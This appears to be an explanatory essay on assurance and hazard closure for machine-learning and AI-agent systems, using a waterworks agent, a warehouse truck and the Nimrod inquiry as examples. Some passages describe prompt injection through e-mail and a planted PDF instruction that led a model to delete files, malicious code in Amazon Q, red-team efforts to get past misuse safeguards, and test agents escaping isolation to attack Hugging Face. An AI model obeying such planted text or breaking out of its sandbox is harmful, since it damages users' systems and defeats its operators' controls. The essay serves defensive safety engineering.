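Engineers can't test a camera model on every image the way they can test a fixed limit at every step of its range. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) sorts the available evidence into four categories and concludes that one category alone is usually not enough.

The first category is a directly measured failure rate:

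*λ* = inputs on which the model fails / all inputs tested

Both counts include only inputs that satisfy the stated assumptions, such as the light level. Suppose the truck's model misses a person in 4 of 1,000 approaches, so *λ* is 0.4 per cent. If all four misses were among 100 approaches in dim light, the rate there is 4 per cent, and the rate in a warehouse with a broken lamp will be closer to 4 per cent than to 0.4. Burton points out that nobody can fully describe the mix of inputs a complex system will meet, so any measured rate is an approximation.

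The second category covers the model's weaknesses and their effects: whether misses occur in a row, which conditions trigger them, and how small a change to the image can cause one. Tests with adversarial patterns belong in this category.

Measures that work during operation make up the third category. What matters is the share of the model's dangerous errors that they catch, known as diagnostic coverage. For the truck's laser scanner, the manufacturer has to measure this share on approaches where the camera has missed the person, because the two sensors might fail on the same people. The braking test with the camera fooled does so. Fifty stops in 50 runs support a coverage of at least 94 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If the camera misses at most 1 approach in 100, both sensors then miss at most about

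0.01 × 0.06 = 0.0006

or 1 approach in 1,700, provided the test covers the kinds of miss that occur in the warehouse.

The fourth category is design work, such as choosing better training data or restricting where the truck may drive. Adversarial training, which M0003 recommends, belongs here. Burton would check its effect with evidence from the first two categories, so hardening the model doesn't support a claim about missed people until someone has tested the hardened model.

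Burton's pedestrian-detection example gives a metric for most of the measures but no results. It is a good checklist of what an argument needs, but it doesn't show that anyone has built a convincing argument.

### Checking the argument itself

A well-organised case can still be wrong, and researchers have rarely studied how to check for this. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (Mohamad, 2023) reviewed 51 studies of security assurance cases, which have the same form as safety cases but argue that a system is acceptably secure. Only a few dealt even partly with the quality of the cases. In most, the researchers who proposed a method also created and validated the examples, with little involvement from industry. Few looked at how to keep a case up to date.

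Mohamad's own method, CASCADE, adds completeness claims and confidence claims. A completeness claim is that the smaller claims at one level cover everything needed to support the larger claim. A confidence claim is that the evidence for a claim is strong enough by a standard set for that case. For the pressure limit, a completeness claim would be that the agent, the console and the network are the only routes for commands. A technician's laptop plugged into the controller would be a defeater for that claim because it is another route.

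Anyone who writes a list can also write that it is complete, so claims of completeness need evidence from someone else. Bandur and colleagues suggest a suitable kind of evidence, a search for further hazards by an independent team of experts that finds none. Mohamad evaluated CASCADE with a cybersecurity expert at Volvo Trucks, who found that it fitted the company's way of working. This is evidence that engineers can use the method, but not that it catches bad arguments.

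Mohamad also found that companies tend to manage security evidence team by team, with no framework for the whole organisation. At the waterworks, the IT department might keep the mail filter's test results while the maintenance team keeps those for the pressure limit. Neither team would notice if the supplier changed the filter's model after the tests cited in the safety case.

### From red-team effort to an estimate of risk

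*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The top claim is that, with safeguards, the assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm. The safeguards include refusal training, filters on requests and answers, identity checks, account bans and daily repairs.

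The developer first measures how much effort it takes to get harmful requests answered. Experts write a set of requests, and a paid red team tries to get answers to them. The developer plots a curve for each tester, showing the number of requests answered against time spent. A second team measures how long it takes to get around an account ban, and the developer adds that time to the first team's total. The developer doesn't ban the first team's accounts, because bans would leave those testers less time to look for weaknesses.

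A model then converts effort into risk. Suppose that an attempt needs *r* requests, and that a person with an unprotected assistant makes *Q* of them a day. The attempt takes *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards it takes *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days, where *E*(*r*) is the time the red team needed to get past them. Expected harm per year is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* the harm from each success, *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of time that people are willing to spend. To find the risk that the assistant adds, the developer subtracts the harm expected if the assistant didn't exist.

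A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the parts interact. Ten people a year make an attempt. Five give up after 40 days and five after 100. Each attempt takes 60 requests to an AI assistant, made at two a day, and anyone who completes them has a 20 per cent chance of success. Without an assistant, nobody reaches that point within 100 days.

| Time to get past the safeguards | Length of an attempt | People who finish | Expected successes a year |
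|---|---|---|---|
| None (no safeguards) | 30 days | 10 | 2 |
| 1 day per request | 90 days | 5 | 1 |
| 1.25 days per request | 105 days | 0 | 0 |

The figure in the last row looks excellent, but it returns to one success a year if the five persistent people would carry on for 110 days. Unlike the 1.25 days, which the red team measured, the 100 days is a judgement. The smooth curves that Clymer and colleagues use remove the sudden jump, but the result still depends on that judgement.

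The model has six stated assumptions, including that attempts are independent and that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. The paper states that some of the six are false but argues that a developer can make all of them conservative. The evidence for each assumption and each estimated quantity is "expert assessment". The argument also requires testers to be at least as capable as the attackers, and the developer supports this claim by hiring skilled people and paying them well for success.

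Finally, the developer promises to keep testing after release and to correct a dangerous deployment within a month. In one simulation with example settings, a jailbreak that defeated all the safeguards took three months to push the risk over the threshold, so a correction within a month was fast enough. The simulation assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't attract more attempts, which seems optimistic.

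Only part of this argument applies to the waterworks. Clymer and colleagues say that such a case is hard to justify where a few requests can cause significant harm or where the harm comes quickly. A single e-mail could lead the agent to order a pressure of 9 bar, and the main could burst three minutes later. The time testers took to get a first message through the mail filter is still useful evidence, but a month to repair the filter would be far too long.

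### Does an attack have a likelihood?

*Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (Braband, 2017) argues against treating attacks like random failures. A valve's past failures help predict its future ones, but the discovery of a single vulnerability can suddenly change the threat. Targeted attacks don't happen at random, and neither do the design faults they exploit. Braband, who works at Siemens, adds that subjective probabilities are difficult to defend to the safety authority that has to accept the assessment.

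He also criticises the risk scoring in a draft industrial security standard that failed to pass its vote. The draft scored likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, multiplied them and derived the required protection from the result. The scores only rank the categories, so multiplying them has no defined meaning. For example, a remote but critical threat scores 1 × 5 = 5 and an unlikely, minor one scores 2 × 2 = 4. Renumbering the five steps as 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 preserves their order, but the products become 6 and 9, so the minor threat ranks higher.

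Braband prefers to start from the attacker's capability. The IEC 62443 standards for industrial control systems define four security levels, from protection against casual or unintended misuse at level 1 to protection against highly motivated attackers with extended resources and specialist skills at level 4. An engineer can then argue that a control holds against a level 3 attacker without saying how many such attackers there are. In the University of York's guidance on the TIGARS golf cart, the credibility of a successful attack also depends on the attacker's capability. *Automated Identification of Safety-Critical Attacks against CPS and Generation of Assurance Case* (Guerra, Castiglione and Lupu, 2025) aims to show that safety properties hold even when a system is under attack or partly compromised. The claim about the pressure limit is of this kind because it assumes that the attacker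 controls the agent.

Those who want an estimate reply that somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and a conditional claim isn't enough to decide that. Anyone who designs for level 3 instead of level 4 has already judged that level 4 attackers are too rare or too uninterested to matter. The definitions even include motivation, which is partly about how likely an attack is. An explicit estimate at least gives colleagues something to challenge. Clymer and colleagues believe that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, but urge caution where the conclusion is sensitive to the model's details. They also warn that very conservative assumptions can amount to "crying wolf".

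Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* that the behaviour of learned components is uncertain enough to require probabilistic claims, and that every practical application has some acceptable level of risk. They measure the probability that a model misclassifies a random input, with inputs weighted by how often they occur in use. This measure suits dim light and unusual postures but not a printed pattern, because an attacker picks the input on which the model is weakest.

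The truck's hazard log rated all three of these causes Occasional. Both sides of the dispute have reason to split that row, because the single rating describes neither the attacker nor the uncertainty. Dim light and posture can have a measured rate. For the pattern, Braband's approach would leave the likelihood column unrated and describe the attacker instead: "owns a copy of the camera model; cannot touch the truck". Readers would then know which attackers the argument leaves out. On the other view, the column should contain a range, such as "between one attempt in 10 years and two a year", with the names of the people who estimated it, the date, and the events that would change it.

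Often the decision needs less than a full estimate. The waterworks accepts at most 0.01 burst mains a year from hostile text, and its pressure limit and relief valve together fail once in 1,000 demands. The design therefore meets the target only if dangerous commands reach the limit no more than

0.01 / 0.001 = 10

times a year. Nobody has to predict the number of attacks to use this result. The engineers only have to ask whether they can rule out an eleventh, and an attacker who can send unlimited e-mail gives them no grounds for doing so.

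## When may a hazard be closed because a mitigation is in place?

On those figures, the waterworks can't justify closing the hazard of a hostile e-mail driving a pump above 6 bar. Someone with editing rights could still mark it "Closed" in the hazard log, but that wouldn't make the pump any safer.

British engineers usually close a hazard using a legal test: the risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A risk passes if reducing it further would take money, time and effort grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), projects formally record each closure with the ALARP justification and a reference to the evidence. The hazard stays open and the justification remains provisional until every mitigation action is complete. The ministry gives the example of a hazard mitigated by an operating procedure, which may be written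 long after engineers identify the hazard.

The recorded reason for closure can also be that the hazard is "out of scope" or "not considered credible". The waterworks could close the hazard for one of these reasons if it removed the agent.

### Who may close a hazard, and on what evidence

Under the UK Ministry of Defence's scheme, only the hazard log's administrator can add, edit or close entries, and everyone else can only read them. The administrator answers to the contractor's safety engineer or the ministry's safety manager. A safety committee regularly reviews outstanding issues, and auditors and regulators can inspect the log.

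Someone who can edit the log does not necessarily have the authority to accept a risk. The US Department of Defense ties that authority to the level of the risk. A senior acquisition executive accepts High risks, the head of a group of programmes accepts Serious ones, and the manager of a single programme can accept Medium and Low ones.

The likelihood score therefore also determines who has to sign off on the risk. If a team carelessly rates a Catastrophic hazard Improbable instead of Occasional, the risk falls from High to Medium. A manager with a delivery date to meet then makes the decision instead of a senior executive, who is best placed to question the score.

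ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, favours the adage "assume it's unsafe until proven safe". It expects verifiable and relevant evidence for the arguments in a safety case. It also expects engineers to identify their key assumptions, explain the basis for them and show how much the conclusions depend on them. One common fault it has found is that an early assumption, such as that two safety systems are far enough apart to survive a fire, is treated as fact in later chapters. Another is that expert judgement nearly always supports the claim and rarely calls for more work.

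### How closure by citation happens

At the waterworks, it might happen like this:

1. An engineer matches the hostile e-mail to AML.T0053, the ATLAS technique in which an attacker uses an agent's tools.
2. The engineer copies one of the linked mitigations, M0020 on guardrails, into the control field.
3. At a review meeting, the team scores the hazard again "with mitigation". Guardrails sound helpful, so Occasional becomes Improbable.
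4. The risk is now Medium and the spreadsheet cell turns from red to yellow. Someone changes the status to "Closed", and the row disappears from the list of outstanding issues.

Each step is honest and takes only a minute or two, but nobody has written a requirement or chosen, configured or tested a guardrail.

The citation doesn't even show which kind of guardrail the waterworks has. A waterworks with only a filter for personal data could truthfully cite M0020, and that filter would let through a command for 9 bar.

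M0020 also recommends continuously evaluating, red-teaming and updating guardrails, and logging their decisions, so a team that cites the entry instead of testing its guardrails is not following it. The identifiers also need checking, because in release 2026.07 the entry's link to the logging mitigation leads to M0021, which covers guidelines, instead of M0024.

One of MITRE's case studies shows that a mitigation can be in place and still fail. In 2024, researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer planted an instruction in a PDF file for a version of Claude that could operate a computer. A log entry saying that the model's guardrails were in place would have been accurate, but the instruction got past them and the model ran a command to delete the user's files.

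### Two versions of the same row

To close the hazard properly, the waterworks has to rule out an eleventh dangerous command in a year. It can't predict how many an attacker will cause, but it can cap the number. Suppose it fits a relay that disconnects the agent whenever the pump controller rejects a command or the relief valve opens. The operations manager may reconnect the agent up to four times a year, each time after finding the cause. As long as the relay works, the agent gets at most five dangerous attempts a year, however many e-mails arrive. With the failure rates used before for the pressure limit and the valve, the expected number of burst mains a year is at most

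5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.005

or one in 200 years. The cap has a price, since five successful e-mails would put the agent out of action for the rest of the year. Operators would then have to set the pumps by hand.

All the entries below are invented.

| Field | Closed by citation | Closed on evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Hostile e-mail | Agent obeys hostile text in an e-mail, a maintenance note or its own memory |
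| Hazard | Wrong pump pressure | Pump set above 6 bar. Low pressure and surges between 3 and 6 bar have separate rows, still open |
| Initial risk | Catastrophic, Occasional: High | Catastrophic, Occasional: High |
| Requirement | None | The pump shall accept no set point above 6 bar from the agent, and the agent shall have no more than five out-of-range attempts a year |
| Control and configuration | AML.M0020 Guardrails | Limit in the pump controller: firmware 2.8, settings file of 5 October. Cut-off relay. Relief valve set to 7 bar |
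| Catalogue release | None | ATLAS 2026.07: M0033 for the limit. Mail filter (M0020) also fitted, with no credit |
| Evidence | None | Controller handled all 363 test commands correctly. Two outside testers failed to widen the limit in 16 hours, after individual passwords replaced the shared one. Relay worked in 40 of 40 trials. Valve inspection records |
| Residual risk | Catastrophic, Improbable: Medium | At most 0.005 burst mains a year, against an accepted 0.01. Excludes attackers inside the pump house |
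| Owner | IT department | Control engineer for the limit and relay; maintenance manager for the valve |
| Accepted by | Not recorded | Operations director, 12 October 2026 |
| Reopen if | Not recorded | Firmware, settings, access rights, or the agent's model or tools change; a new command route appears; the relay trips and nobody finds the cause; a new ATLAS release adds a relevant technique; the tests are over 12 months old |
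| Status | Closed | Closed |

Improbable generally means less than one chance in a million, so the risk listed in the row closed by citation is far lower than the risk that a fixed limit, a relief valve and a relay can justify in the other row. A reader who sorted the log by residual risk would conclude that the untested guardrail was the better protection.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. A safety case completed the year before should have identified the danger.

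BAE Systems did the first two phases of that safety case. According to the review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the company left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* gives the second figure as over 30 per cent. The fire hazard from the duct, H73, was in both groups, so the two figures can't be added to give 70 per cent.

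The fatal hazard, H73, was therefore still open when BAE Systems handed over its work. Its accurate status as open didn't help, because the people responsible for checking it failed to do so. Haddon-Cave's review found that BAE Systems gave the misleading impression at meetings in 2004 that it had finished the task. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The Ministry of Defence's project team later classed H73 as "Tolerable", which the review says it plainly was not.

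The safety case also relied on claims that were false or had little support. The Military Aviation Authority lists several:

| Claim in the safety case | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the zone | The zone had neither |
| The duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout flights |
| Insulation covered the duct | It had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some parts of the ducting |
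| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

The claim about fire suppression comes closest to closure by citation, because it names a suitable kind of control but nobody had checked that the aircraft had it. According to the Military Aviation Authority, such a claim could also discourage people from thinking further about the fire hazard. The entry "AML.M0020 Guardrails" in the waterworks' log could have the same effect on the next engineer who reads it.

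People who flew or repaired Nimrods could have corrected some of these claims in minutes. But Haddon-Cave says in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that operators at the aircraft's home base had no part in drawing up the safety case and that very few knew it existed. He calls the result "paper safety". A waterworks could guard against this by having a night-shift operator and a maintenance technician read each row before anyone closes it.

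Haddon-Cave also recommends an article by Tim Kelly of the University of York, who warns about safety cases that claim "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refer readers to the hazard log for proof. If the log in turn refers them to ATLAS, they will find general advice written without knowledge of the pump.

Those involved in the Nimrod safety case widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. An agent's incident-free record can mislead in the same way. According to MITRE, in July 2025 someone added code to the coding assistant Amazon Q that told an agent to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon released the altered version, but a syntax error protected users by stopping the code from running.

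### Controls that exist but don't hold

The Nimrod safety case listed a fire suppression system in a zone that didn't have one. A control can also exist but fail to do what it is named for. OpenAI's August 2026 report, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, describes an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, by agents that were supposed to be isolated during a security test. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during security tests in misconfigured environments.

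These tests show that a log entry of "isolated environment" can be wrong even at companies expert in AI agents. They were tests of hacking ability, so they don't show how often isolation fails in ordinary use. An engineer can check a sandbox's network limit in a few minutes by trying to reach an outside address from inside it, and can repeat the check after every change.

### The case for accepting generic measures

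Safety engineers already give credit for measures on a list. IEC 61508-3 is the software part of the general international standard for electronic safety systems. Tables in its 2010 edition rate development techniques for four safety integrity levels (SILs), from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4. Semi-formal methods of specifying software, such as state diagrams, are "recommended" at SIL 1 and 2 and "highly recommended" at SIL 3 and 4.

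The tables don't give the number of faults that each technique removes. If the developer of a pump controller gets credit for using a technique without measuring its benefit, a waterworks that follows M0026 on agent permissions can reasonably ask for similar credit.

British practice on ALARP supports this argument. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator for workplace safety, usually compares an employer's measures with relevant good practice instead of asking for a calculation from first principles. For example, an employer doesn't have to estimate the yearly number of injuries before putting a guard on a saw. ONR also expects a nuclear safety case to show that a site follows good engineering practice. AI security is a new field, and the MITRE and OWASP catalogues may be the best available record of what its practitioners consider sensible. A team that leaves out a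 well-known measure should be able to explain why.

Demanding full evidence for every row would also give minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, a fault Haddon-Cave criticises in safety cases. For a minor hazard, such as the agent filing a maintenance note in the wrong folder, the waterworks can reasonably cite a standard permission setting, check that it is on and close the row.

### What the older lists have that ATLAS and OWASP lack

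IEC 61508 sets stricter requirements when more risk reduction is needed, but the ATLAS mitigation M0020 is the same whether an agent answers questions about bills or controls a pump. OWASP's AISVS has three levels, which makes it closer to IEC 61508 than the Top 10 lists are.

The tables in IEC 61508 can also rate a technique as "not recommended". In the 2010 edition, using artificial intelligence to correct faults has this rating from SIL 2 to SIL 4. Developers who use a "not recommended" technique, or leave out a "highly recommended" one, should give their reasons and agree them with the assessor. ATLAS has no "not recommended" rating, so it has no standard way to mark defensive distillation as a method that attackers have beaten.

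The assessor has to be independent, and more so as the possible consequences get worse or the SIL rises. At SIL 1, another person may be enough, while SIL 4 requires a separate organisation. Neither MITRE nor OWASP checks that a company citing an entry has followed it.

The most important difference is that the IEC tables never replace the safety requirement. A developer who uses every "highly recommended" technique still has to specify what the software must do and show that it does. So even in functional safety, naming a listed technique wouldn't close a hazard.

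Good practice has a similar condition, because HSE uses the term for standards it has recognised as satisfying the law when they are applied appropriately to a relevant case. A mitigation doesn't gain that recognition just because MITRE or OWASP publishes it. Where a hazard is new, or good practice doesn't fully cover it, the employer has to compare the risk with the cost of reducing it. A language model that controls water pressure is probably such a case.

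An adaptive attacker weakens the analogy further, though more for some measures than for others. The software techniques in IEC 61508 are mainly meant to prevent or find design faults. Unlike a design fault that a developer has removed, a blocked attacker can look for another way in, so a learned guardrail can go from good practice to known weakness while its catalogue entry stays the same. The analogy holds better for the fixed pressure limit, which engineers can check by ordinary code review and testing. An attacker can still target the passwords, so the evidence in the second row includes an attempt to widen the limit.

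The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 calls for a separate analysis of security threats where malicious action is reasonably foreseeable. The standard doesn't present its technique tables as a defence against attackers.

A mitigation listed in MITRE ATLAS or by OWASP can support a claim that a team has done what competent engineers normally do. It shouldn't be used to lower the estimated likelihood of a catastrophic hazard until someone has tested the control built from it.

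### Six questions before closure

1. Which safety requirement does the control meet, and what result counts as a pass?
2. Which device or software version is in use, with which settings, and does someone who works with it confirm this?
3. Who tried to defeat the control, with what access and for how long, and what did they find?
4. What risk remains, including from causes that the control doesn't cover and hazards that it creates?
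5. Who owns the control, and has someone with authority over a risk of this size accepted what remains?
6. Which changes, incidents or dates will reopen the hazard?

The row closed by citing a mitigation fails the first question. The Nimrod's fire suppression system would have failed the second, because inspecting the zone would have shown that no system was installed there.

### Options short of closure

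If a team can't answer all six questions, the hazard stays open, but the system may still be usable. According to Haddon-Cave, organisations normally release systems with limitations. The waterworks could let the agent read pressures and draft reports but remove its permission to change set points. The manufacturer could allow the truck to run only at night, in aisles where locked gates keep people out. Such restrictions have to be enforced physically or in software, because staff on a busy shift can easily forget an instruction not to use a function.

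Interim acceptance lets the system run for a limited time while work continues. The UK Ministry of Defence says equipment shouldn't go into use, even for trials, before someone has formally declared its risks ALARP. It allows that declaration while some measures are outstanding only in exceptional military circumstances and under strict guidelines. ONR warns about companies deferring problems to an action plan with uncertain dates. An interim acceptance should therefore name the person who accepts the risk, the temporary protection and the expiry date. At the waterworks, the agent's permission to change set points could expire automatically on that date, so that the agent can't keep changing them if the work is late.

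A hazard may also belong to someone else, in which case the Ministry of Defence tells projects to pass the information to the person with authority for that area and to record that they have done so. If part of the hazard needs a relief valve, the supplier of the waterworks' agent could transfer that part to the waterworks' maintenance manager. The supplier should then mark it "Transferred" in its own log, with the manager's name and the date the manager agreed to take it. The hazard stays open in the waterworks' log until the valve is in the pipe and someone has tested it.
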